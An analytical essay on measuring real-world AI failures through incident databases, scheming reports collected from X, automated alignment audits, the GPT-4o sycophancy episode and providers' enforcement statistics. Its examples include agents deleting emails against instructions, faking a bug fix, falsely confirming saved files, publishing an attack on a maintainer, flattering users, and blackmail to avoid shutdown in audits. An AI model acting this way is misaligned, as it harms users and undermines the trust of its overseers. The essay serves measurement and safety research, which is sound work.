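AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Another analysis of the same database put the 2025 figure at 346. The OECD monitor's figures are far higher. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives a monthly count of 435 incidents at the start of 2026, more than AIID recorded in all of 2025. By mid-2026 the monitor had logged 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, compared with 1,460 incidents in AIID. Both databases probably draw on much the same news, so most of this sixfold difference in incidents must come from how they collect and merge stories.

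Even within one database, the count for a given year changes because editors keep adding old cases. On 21 September 2026, the five recent entries on the front page of the AI Incident Database included one about a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest for tracking his wife with a licence-plate reader had been local news in October 2022. Another was about a knife attack on three children in Zurich in October 2024, which the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. An analyst would count the Zurich attack in 2024 if sorting by date of incident, but in 2026 if sorting by date of entry. Differences like this, or downloading the data on different days, could easily explain the gap between 346 and 362.

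The definition of a single case matters even more. For their estimate of harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues also searched both databases for matching cases. In AIID they found two matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. Only six of those twelve described individual people. Three were composite stories, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association, and three were reports of safety tests in which chatbots had given bad answers. Checking a safety benchmark against the twelve entries would therefore partly mean comparing it with other tests.

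When the researchers tried to count harmful conversations instead of entries, their total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of these came from two composite entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A filtered download from the OECD monitor contained 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing composite stories and duplicates, the researchers had one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

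#### A count logged as an incident

On 29 August 2026, the monitor logged a news story about a count of AI incidents. According to the OECD's summary, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, more than 300 cases came to light in July in which AI systems had escaped their users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully, nearly twice as many as in June. The figures came from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds.

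The monitor has a label, "complementary information", for stories that provide background or report reactions. According to the automated explanation for this entry, the label does not apply because the article is mainly about the incidents themselves. The monitor therefore classified the story as an incident, which raised the total by one although nothing new had happened. The entry combines more than 300 incidents, and any that had already made the news may now be in the monitor twice. The entry is dated August, although the incidents were from July. Someone who noticed a rise in the monitor's figures might take it as independent support for the Observatory's findings, when it came partly from press coverage of those findings.

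One such entry barely changes a total of more than 9,000. But the self-harm search went from 77 matches to 3 cases, which suggests that composite stories and duplicates make up most of the count on some subjects.

### Which failures make the news

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. An error that affected Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, passed all six and was entered in AIID. She had agreed to let an AI system transcribe her first appointment with a urologist, and it falsely recorded that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The error was detectable because it was in writing. Green could attribute it to AI because the clinic had asked for her consent, and her medical record preserved it. Australia's public broadcaster reported her story in August 2026, a contributor submitted the article to AIID in September, and the case fitted the database's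 definition. If the system had instead left out an allergy she had mentioned, she might never have known, and the failure would have stopped at the first filter.

Mengesha and colleagues also judge which failures are likely to be recorded. They give the best chance to sudden, dramatic and clearly AI-related harm to an English-speaking consumer with the means to complain, and a moderate chance to algorithmic bias that people challenge in court. Their example of a failure unlikely to be recorded is a hypothetical credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem. These are reasoned judgements, and nobody has measured the probabilities.

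The databases also appear to be biased towards English. Richards and colleagues state that AIID's reports come almost exclusively from English-language media and that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the press are submitted. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes all three databases as relying mostly on English-language sources. Both papers mention this as a limitation, but neither measures it. Some cases do come from other languages. The Zurich attack entered AIID through a Swiss article in German, and some contributors use translation software to find cases. Still, if most contributors submit what they happen to read, the bias is very likely real and large. The totals would therefore hardly change if a model became much safer in Hindi or Swahili.

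Individual contributors' interests also influence the record. Seven AIID incidents concern ShotSpotter, which US police use to locate gunfire by sound, and Richards and colleagues suspect this reflects the attention of a few editors who submitted many of the reports. The OECD is similarly cautious with its own data. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and analyses each theme's share of media coverage.

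### Why the counts rarely bear on a benchmark gain

To check a benchmark gain against incidents, an analyst has to know which model and version each incident involved. AIID has fields for the system's developer and the organisation that deployed it. Richards and colleagues found that both were unknown in 9.4% of incidents, mostly deepfakes, so at least one is usually known, but a company's name doesn't identify a model. Four of the five entries on AIID's front page in September 2026 involved licence-plate readers, a medical transcription tool or apps that make fake nude images. The fifth, the Zurich entry, was about a general-purpose chatbot, but its title uses the name "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models.

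Much of the total comes from systems that chatbot safety benchmarks don't cover. The 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues analysed included 41 Tesla crashes and 44 scams, nearly all of which used deepfakes. If criminals switched to a better voice-cloning tool, the AIID total would rise even if chatbots had become much safer. An analyst can filter these cases out, but very few remain. The AIID search for self-harm found six individual cases for 2025, far fewer than the roughly 49 needed to detect a halved failure rate.

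The entries also seldom record whether anyone fixed the failure. Since 2023, AIID's editors have tagged reports that contain a response from the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues judged only five of the 163 tagged reports to be official responses, and those five did not explain what the company had learned or would do differently. Without a date for the fix, an analyst can't compare the periods before and after it.

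### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* appears from its title to compare benchmark results with real harm. The study collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or could plausibly have done so. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. For each incident, the researchers recorded the harm to the child, any wider harm to society, and the failure most directly involved.

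| Type of failure | Incidents | Share | Most common failure of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, product design and governance | 779 | 59% | Use that violates the norms of its setting (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

From this the study concludes that harm to children comes mostly from how people deploy and use AI, and that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm in the wrong setting. That may well be true, but the study did not examine any benchmarks, look up how the models involved had scored on safety tests, or check whether existing test prompts covered the failures. It could not have matched incidents with scores because it did not record which company had provided or deployed each system.

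The table can't replace that comparison, because its types of failure don't match what benchmarks test. For example, Snap's chatbot My AI discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The study classifies this under deployment, but a benchmark could easily test for it by telling the model that the user is 13. Refusal benchmarks also test whether a model goes along with malicious requests, which the study counts as misuse. In another case, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and police handcuffed a student. The study counts this as model behaviour, though no chatbot benchmark would have caught it. So the 15% in the model-behaviour row is not an estimate of the share of incidents that benchmarks could have caught in advance.

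The classification is also somewhat uncertain. Two researchers independently classified 150 of the incidents. Before they settled their disagreements, their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions, and the study calls its findings on failures provisional. The two disagreed most about whether a case violated norms or regulations, and whether a use was improper or malicious. Each pair of options is in the same row of the table, so the row totals are probably more reliable than the score suggests.

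The individual cases are more persuasive than the totals. Students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so no safeguard that responds to the user's age or distress could have protected them. In another case, a 14-year-old formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. According to the study, such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule. If so, scores on a benchmark that grades one answer at a time could rise a lot without these conversations becoming any safer.

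### Incidents compared with usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to adjust incident counts for usage, to produce a measure for AI like deaths per vehicle mile. No source provides the total number of failures or the total amount of use, so the paper proposes combining several partial series into one index of failures and one of use, both with 2023 as the base year.

The incident index averages four series:

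- AIID incidents that involve generative or frontier AI.
- OpenAI's content moderation figures and its reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material.
- Anthropic's account bans and its reports to NCMEC.
- Lawsuits about generative AI, of which 173 date from 2023 to 2025.

The usage index combines monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process (in tokens), and company spending on model access. Spending counts double to balance the consumer figures.

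By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.26 times. Incidents per unit of usage had therefore fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level. The proposal then recalculated the ratio, leaving out one or two series at a time, and compared individual series.

| Comparison | Ratio in 2025 (2023 = 100%) |
|---|---|
| All series | 19.6% |
| Without ChatGPT users | 11.2% |
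| Without AIID incidents | 30.9% |
| AIID incidents and company spending only | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits and company spending only | 12.1% |
| OpenAI moderation and ChatGPT messages only | 87.5% (2024 = 100%) |

The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two series. It rose only when the calculation excluded both AIID and the lawsuits, leaving only company figures. In that version the incident index reached 145.8 times its 2023 level. The proposal attributes this to missing data for 2023, which is plausible, since Anthropic reported nothing to NCMEC that year and neither company has complete figures. But because of those gaps, the company figures can't confirm the fall without at least one of the two public counts, both of which depend on people noticing failures and pursuing them.

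OpenAI's moderation and ChatGPT message figures are useful to compare because both come from one company. From 2024 to 2025, moderation grew 5.1-fold and messages 5.8-fold, so moderation per message fell by only about an eighth. This may understate the improvement, because a company that invests in detection finds more violations.

The published figures also don't quite follow from the method described. If the incident index is a simple average of four series, leaving one out can raise it from 3.77 to at most 5.03, but the proposal's figure without AIID is 5.94. The calculation must include another adjustment, probably for the series with no data for 2023.

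#### Whether bias could explain the fall

Leaving out one series at a time shows whether the result depends on that series, but it doesn't reveal a bias that several series share, such as the growing under-reporting that the proposal suspects. Under-reporting would explain the whole fall in the ratio only if the share of failures that reach the combined index dropped by a factor of about five between 2023 and 2025. A fall from 50% to 38% in the share of cases that pass each of the six filters would be enough to cause that drop. Nobody has shown that this happened, and growing press interest in AI may have had the opposite effect.

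The usage index has other problems. Models that reason at length before answering process far more text per question, and Google's token figures include the AI built into its search. Both make usage appear to have grown faster than the number of chances a model had to do harm. But access to models of a given quality has become cheaper, so company spending understates the growth in use. Company moderation figures count prevented harm as well as actual harm. This tends to inflate the incident index, so according to the proposal, the real fall was larger than it appears.

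Recorded incidents have almost certainly grown more slowly than usage. It seems more likely than not that actual failures have too, but this is less clear. Reporting would have to have dropped fivefold to cancel the fall in incidents relative to usage, and some of the biases make that fall look too small. The proposal calls its conclusion directional and doesn't claim statistical significance, since it has only three annual data points.

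Even a real fall in the index would not confirm a gain on any particular benchmark, because the index combines all companies, models and kinds of failure, and ordinary low-risk use may have grown fastest. Some of the lawsuits aren't about how models behave. The search terms used to select them included the names of training datasets, so the series can include copyright claims over training data, which safer answers would not prevent.

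### Failures that benchmarks leave out

Incident databases are much better at showing that a kind of failure exists than at measuring how often it happens. A single well-documented case is enough to show this, even when incidents are under-reported and usage data is missing. The false report of drug use in Rebecca Green's medical record is an example. A refusal benchmark would not have revealed it, because nobody made a harmful request and the system did the task it was given. Anyone who tests medical transcription tools can now check for this error.

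Public incident databases help with the narrow coverage that Yu and colleagues found in their review of safety benchmarks. Benchmark designers can compare database entries with their test prompts and look for failures that no prompt would trigger. The child-incident study includes several candidates, such as 79 cases of compulsive use and 146 in which the main failure was either excessive trust in a system or a design that made the system seem misleadingly human.

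An entry still needs checking before it is used as a test, since AIID accepts allegations and the OECD monitor uses language models to sort entries. A failure's absence from a database is weak evidence that the failure is rare. For example, the child study classified none of its incidents as desensitisation, a gradual harm that would rarely make the news even if it were common.

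## Failures that users report

Users post screenshots of many AI failures that never reach a journalist. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, collected such posts from X (formerly Twitter) for *Scheming in the wild*. They were looking for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction. An incident did not have to harm anyone to be counted.

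Posts like these come from ordinary use, so evaluation awareness should matter less, though it may still matter a little. In a few of the posts, Google's Gemini models mistook a real conversation for a test and adjusted their answers accordingly.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. It collected posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word linked to scheming (such as "bypass" or "sabotage") or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model then removed clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep borderline cases.

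A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their images and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. A post needed to show clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour to score 5, and an ordinary error had to be the less plausible explanation. The evidence could be partial, or the behaviour minor. Finally, the researchers merged posts about the same event.

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
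|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

Merging posts about the same event lowered the count considerably, because 112 of the 895 posts were about one event. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets a model act through a user's accounts, had deleted or archived hundreds of emails while the user kept telling it to stop. The merging wasn't perfect. Five posts about the coding tool Replit were counted as five incidents, though the researchers described one as a round-up and two as later reports of events already counted. A few errors like these hardly change the total of 698 incidents.

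To check the grader, two human reviewers scored 52 posts with the same rubric. Their agreement was 0.70 on weighted kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha and gives large disagreements more weight. Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the reviewers' consensus, the highest of nine models. This doesn't show that it grades better than a person, because the consensus was usually the average of the two human scores. Averaging partly cancels out each reviewer's quirks, which makes the consensus easier to agree with than one reviewer.

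The check is also too small to confirm the total of 698. Only about one screened post in 205 scored 5 or more. If Opus 4.6 wrongly gave such a score to one in 1,000 of the posts it read, about 180 of the 895 would be false alarms. Even a flawless result on 52 posts would only show, by the rule of three, that the error rate is below about 6%, so the total could be well off. The trend is more reliable, because false alarms should grow in proportion to the number of posts screened, which grew much more slowly than the number of incidents. A constant rate of false alarms would therefore hide part of the rise.

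### A fivefold rise in four months

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the first month of the search with the last, and used two other counts from X as baselines.

| | 12 Oct – 12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb – 12 Mar 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts reporting possible scheming (passed the first screening) | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

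More talk about AI doesn't explain the whole rise in incidents, which grew almost three times as fast as posts about AI misbehaviour. The upward trend also remained in a regression that controlled for both baselines. The published coefficient implies that incidents grew by about 27% a month with those controls, compared with about 47% without them.

But neither baseline measures how much people use agents. The incidents mostly involve agents, and agent use could grow a lot while complaints about AI in general barely changed. If the entire 1.7-fold rise in posts came from users becoming readier to post about failures, and the failure rate stayed constant, agent runs would need to grow 2.9-fold, or about 30% a month, to produce 4.9 times as many incidents. That seems quite plausible. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, so people can hardly have used it in the first month of the search, and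 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released models better suited to agent work before the last month. OpenClaw may also have changed the mix of users by attracting people who give an agent access to their whole inbox.

Better evidence could also have raised the count. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts as an incident. A post with incomplete evidence or unclear context gets a 4. If users learned to attach the full log instead of a cropped screenshot, a post about behaviour that scored 4 in October would score 5 in March, without any change in the models. This would also explain why the share of screened posts that became incidents rose from 0.21% to 0.61%.

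Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reliably track changes in how prone models are to scheme, because they don't know how many interactions gave a model the chance to scheme when it didn't. They write that wider deployment, heavier use and changes in reporting could also explain changes in the number of reports. They also say that X attracts technology professionals, so coding agents are probably over-represented and uses in health care or education under-represented. Many developers can't post their employer's logs. Screenshots, unlike shared chat links, can also be faked.

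They consider it even harder to tell scheming from malfunction. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood the instruction, and they think such misunderstandings could explain most of the serious damage they found. In one case, Google's coding tool Antigravity erased a user's entire drive when told to clear a cache. In several other cases, much of the evidence of intent is a confession the model made when the user confronted it. One agent said it had faked a bug fix "so you'd stop being angry". Models tend to agree with an accusing user, so a confession like this is weak evidence of why the agent did it, though the fake fix is much better evidence that something went wrong.

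As with the public databases, the individual cases are more informative than the trend. They show that some behaviours known mainly from experiments also occur in real use. In the highest-scoring incident (8 out of 9), in February 2026, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not ask for anything like this.

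#### The count after March

The Centre has continued the search as the Loss of Control Observatory. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures the Centre published on 28 August, gives 158 incidents for June, 306 for July and 1,664 for the year so far. The OECD monitor logged the news story about this near-doubling as an incident. If incidents are roughly independent, the increase from June to July is far too large to be chance.

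However, the 306 incidents in July are slightly fewer than the 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that describes a chart from the Guardian, reports that the count peaked in March, fell over the next few months and then surged. The count almost doubled from June to July, so the apparent trend depends on the starting month. If agent use kept growing between March and July, as it very likely did, there were fewer reported incidents per run in July than in March. Agents may have become safer, or users may have stopped posting about agents that ignore instructions because this no longer surprised them.

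### Falling scores in automated audits

Results from developers' own tests moved in the opposite direction in 2025. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, describes automated audits in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He considers them the best measure of how aligned a model is, though a very imperfect one. An auditing model receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make the tested model misbehave. Another model then judges the transcript.

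By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May), and Opus 4.5 (November) was better still. Leike says OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is on a par with Opus 4.5 and that Google's models improved too. AEI, a US think tank, names xAI as an exception to the trend.

The audit gains came between May and November, and the search of X began in October, so the two periods only partly overlap. Still, people were using the better-scoring models in the months when reports rose fivefold. The gains may have lowered the failure rate, but they did not stop the number of reports from rising.

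Growing exposure could reconcile the two trends even if the audits are sound. If the models' failure rate per run halved over the four months of the X study and reporting again grew 1.7-fold, agent runs would have had to grow almost sixfold to produce the observed rise in incidents. That is a large increase, but exposure also varies between runs. An agent that works for an hour with access to a company's servers has far more chances to do damage than one that edits a single file.

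The audits and the posts also concern rather different failures. Leike reports that agentic misalignment has been essentially zero in Anthropic's models since Sonnet 4.5. The term refers to models harming people in pursuit of a goal, for example by blackmailing someone to avoid a shutdown. Most of the incidents from X are more mundane, such as agents deleting files, getting around a permission or claiming to have done work they hadn't. A model that no longer blackmails people in audits can still push code to a live website without asking. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, lists dishonesty and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) among the problems not yet fully solved. It also argues that alignment work needs to look beyond isolated conversations to systems with vast numbers of agents.

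The combined count also hides differences between models. The incidents reported on X involve Claude, Grok, Gemini, Kimi, Replit and others, so the total could easily hide an improvement in one developer's models. The grader recorded which model each post named, so a breakdown by model is possible, but comparing models would also require usage figures for each one.

Developers may also have, in effect, trained their models to pass the audits. AEI quotes Leike as saying that Anthropic finally has "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning one that a team can improve step by step. He says that the audits guided Anthropic's work on fixing misalignment, and that its researchers made training data specifically to address agentic misalignment. This is how adaptive overfitting comes about, but a team that was really solving the problem would do the same, so the falling scores are compatible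 with both.

Anthropic found a training dataset that made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests, and removed it. The resulting model was less aware of tests and less misaligned, so Leike thinks this awareness explains only a small part of the progress, though he doesn't claim this for other companies' models. In a post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one researcher was less confident in the audits and was unsure whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

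More agent use and different kinds of failure probably explain most of the contrast, since both are hard to doubt and neither requires the audits to be flawed. But this is a judgement about plausibility. The posts can't show that the models' failure rate fell or that the audit gains are misleading.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings inside a product avoid several of these problems. When a ChatGPT user gives an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the developer knows which version of the model wrote the answer and how many answers that version gave in total. These ratings can still be misleading, as OpenAI's were in April 2025 for a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

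The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

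Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

- Its automated tests generally looked good. None of the tests it ran before a release tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block one focused mostly on malicious users.
- It had given the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic. The ratings and usage patterns suggested that they liked it.
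- Some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI went with the users' ratings and launched, which it later called the wrong decision. The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday. Users soon complained about the flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the episode, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines that celebrated hunger. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

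OpenAI began withdrawing a sycophantic update four days after the rollout started, whereas the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database took months on average to be reported. Users noticed the sycophancy quickly because it was common and appeared in ordinary conversations with a huge number of people. Four days of complaints would probably not have revealed an update that doubled the rate of a rare failure.

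The sycophancy episode is usually described as a testing failure, which it was, since OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The field data was also misleading. The A/B test used real people making real requests, but it favored the sycophantic model because it measured whether users liked the answers.

### Failures that please the user

People report a failure when it bothers them. A user notices at once when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, and has good reason to complain. But a user whose bad business plan gets praised is pleased, and may never learn that the praise was undeserved. In the count formula, the chance that someone notices this kind of failure is close to zero. Ratings can also be misleading, because the pleased user may well give the response a thumbs-up.

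User ratings can improve even when a chatbot gives worse advice. Suppose 10,000 users each ask a chatbot about a plan that is a bad idea. If the chatbot approves of the plan, 6% of users give a thumbs-up and 1% a thumbs-down. If it objects, 3% give a thumbs-up and 3% a thumbs-down. The old version approves of 1,000 of the plans and the new version approves of 4,000. Thumbs-up ratings then rise from 330 to 420 and thumbs-down ratings fall from 280 to 220, although the new version approves of four times as many bad plans.

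| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans it approves of | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 330 | 420 |
| Thumbs-down | 280 | 220 |
| Positive share of ratings | 54% | 66% |

The failure has become four times as common, but the ratings have improved. If a developer went from the new version back to the old one, the failure rate would fall by three quarters and the ratings would fall too, so a real benchmark gain on sycophancy would look like a decline. Knowing the number of conversations doesn't correct this error, and a larger sample would only make the wrong conclusion more precise.

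The percentages are invented, but some evidence supports their direction. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and Anthropic's study of disempowering conversations found a similar bias in ratings. Timing makes the problem worse, because users rate an answer within seconds, while the consequences of bad advice may take months to appear. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

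Another reason not to use ratings as a check after training on them is that the model has learned to produce answers people rate highly, so high ratings mostly show that the training worked.

The sycophancy showed up in users' complaints but not in their ratings because the two came from people in different situations. Someone who gives a thumbs-up is judging a single answer to their own question. Many of those who complained in public had seen other people's screenshots or were deliberately probing the model, like the user who pretended to have an eating disorder. Someone who really had one might have found the answer comforting and not reported it.

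Users may be satisfied with a response until they discover that it was false. Among the incidents from X, Claude Opus 4.6 twice confirmed that it had saved a user's files when it hadn't, and the user found out only after losing the data. Grok, xAI's chatbot, told a user for months that their suggested edits to its encyclopedia were in a review queue that did not exist. The transcript study includes only deceptions that somebody discovered, so its count could fall if models became better at deceiving people.

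Developers can also look for signs of trouble in the conversations themselves instead of waiting for users to report them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to work out what the model did wrong from how users respond. This should catch many failures that annoy users but go unreported. It is less likely to catch flattery, because a flattered user responds with thanks. Finding flattery requires someone to judge the answers independently of how users reacted, as OpenAI's expert testers did, though only vaguely.

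The same bias affects how much a model's record in use can reassure its developer. Anthropic audited its own and OpenAI's models as they stood in early summer 2025, and wrote that the models' time in deployment gave some assurance against further major surprises. That is reasonable for failures such as deleted files, which users notice and complain about. But months without complaints are much weaker evidence about sycophancy, a concern the audit raised for every model except OpenAI's o3.

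## Abuse-monitoring and enforcement statistics

Most of what outsiders know about misuse comes from the providers' own monitoring. Providers publish some of the results as *enforcement counts*, such as the number of accounts banned. These counts measure what a provider did, which depends on much more than how often its model failed. This limits their value as evidence of model failures, even though they are large, come from the companies that hold the logs, and look more reliable than a few hundred news stories.

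### From a flag to a published figure

An enforcement count is the result of several steps. A classifier scans conversations or uploaded files and flags suspicious ones. Staff or another model reviews some or all of the flags. The provider then decides whether to warn the user, ban the account or report it to the authorities. Finally, someone adds up the actions, following rules about what counts as an action.

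In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people misuse a service, each through one account. The classifier flags half of the accounts, reviewers confirm 80% of those flags, and the provider bans 75% of the confirmed accounts and warns the rest. It then reports 3,000 bans. The table shows how that number changes if one assumption changes.

| Change | Bans |
|---|---|
| None | 3,000 |
| Reviewers confirm every correct flag | 3,750 |
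| The provider bans at once instead of sometimes warning | 4,000 |
| The classifier flags 80% of the accounts | 4,800 |
| Each misuser spreads the same activity over four accounts | 12,000 |
| All four changes together | 32,000 |

The count can grow more than tenfold while the same 10,000 people make the same requests. Mistaken bans of innocent users would add to every row. The calculation doesn't include the model's answers. A provider may ban someone for a request that the model refused, so users would still be banned even if the model refused every harmful request.

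### Anthropic's banned accounts

Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table also includes the company's earlier half-yearly figures, which start with the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
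| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic publishes these figures without the number of accounts or conversations, so they don't give a rate. It also doesn't explain the eightfold jump in 2026. Wider grounds for a ban may have contributed to earlier growth, but they can't explain that jump, because they were already listed for the second half of 2025, when bans only doubled. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed only violations of its usage policy. In the next edition, Anthropic (2026) added its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions, so the total could include someone who wrote harmless emails with Claude from an unsupported country.

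Replacement accounts could explain more of the 11.4 million bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that help AI companies copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. When Anthropic bans one of a reseller's accounts, a new one replaces it, and a single network managed more than 20,000 accounts. Fewer than 600 networks of that size would account for all the bans. Whether they did is unknown, but the number of bans is a poor measure of the number of misusers. Many of the requests in such an operation may also be harmless on their own, so a refusal benchmark would not cover them.

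Appeals give a rough indication of how many bans were mistaken. The 42,000 successful appeals amount to 0.4% of all bans, which probably underestimates the share of wrongful bans because many innocent users won't have appealed. The 11% success rate of appeals is probably an overestimate, because innocent users have more reason to appeal. That rate tripled in 2026, so either more of the new bans were mistaken or Anthropic judged appeals more leniently.

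### Selected cases in threat reports

Providers also publish threat reports, which describe how particular groups misused their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations, from espionage to fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Cases chosen this way can't give a failure rate or show whether misuse is becoming more common.

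Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse involved the Fable or Mythos models. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that its safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, but it could also be because few attackers could get access to the model. Without usage figures for each model, we can't tell how many cases to expect, so the enforcement statistics are a weak check on the claim.

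OpenAI's threat reports are case studies too. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes a network that used invented personas to encourage online criticism of the United States, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, covers a single cluster of accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a running total of over 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. That total can only grow, and how fast it grows depends on how many investigations OpenAI finishes and decides to publish. Google's Threat Intelligence Group also publishes accounts of how state-backed and criminal groups have used its Gemini models.

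In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the actor's profile, the model's contribution and the possible impact. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

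This is a share of the selected accounts, not a rate of misuse per user or conversation. The researchers selected accounts with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques, and a change in which accounts met that standard could produce the same rise. For example, if they selected 100 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones, the riskier share would be 33%. If they had to leave out 120 of the low-risk accounts for lack of detail, the share would be 56%, even though the same 300 people were misusing the model.

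Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also note that attackers asked for less help building tools (about 12% fewer requests) and more help exploring networks they had already broken into (about 9% more). This shift makes some real change more likely, but it was modest and was measured in the same selected accounts.

### Misuse that moves elsewhere

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation. Someone with accounts at several providers can easily take a refused request to another one. They can also use an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without a provider monitoring its use.

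The table gives an invented example. Provider A releases a model that refuses more requests, and 400 of its 1,000 misusers leave. Of these, 100 give up, 100 go to provider B and 200 switch to open-weight models.

| Misusers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 1,000 | 600 | −40% |
| Provider B | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| Both providers | 1,200 | 900 | −25% |
| Open-weight models | 300 | 500 | +67% |
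| Total | 1,500 | 1,400 | −7% |

Adding up all providers' figures corrects for moves between them, but still makes the improvement look more than three times as large as it was. Provider A's benchmark gain was real, because its model does refuse more, but A's own figures greatly overstate how much misuse the gain prevented.

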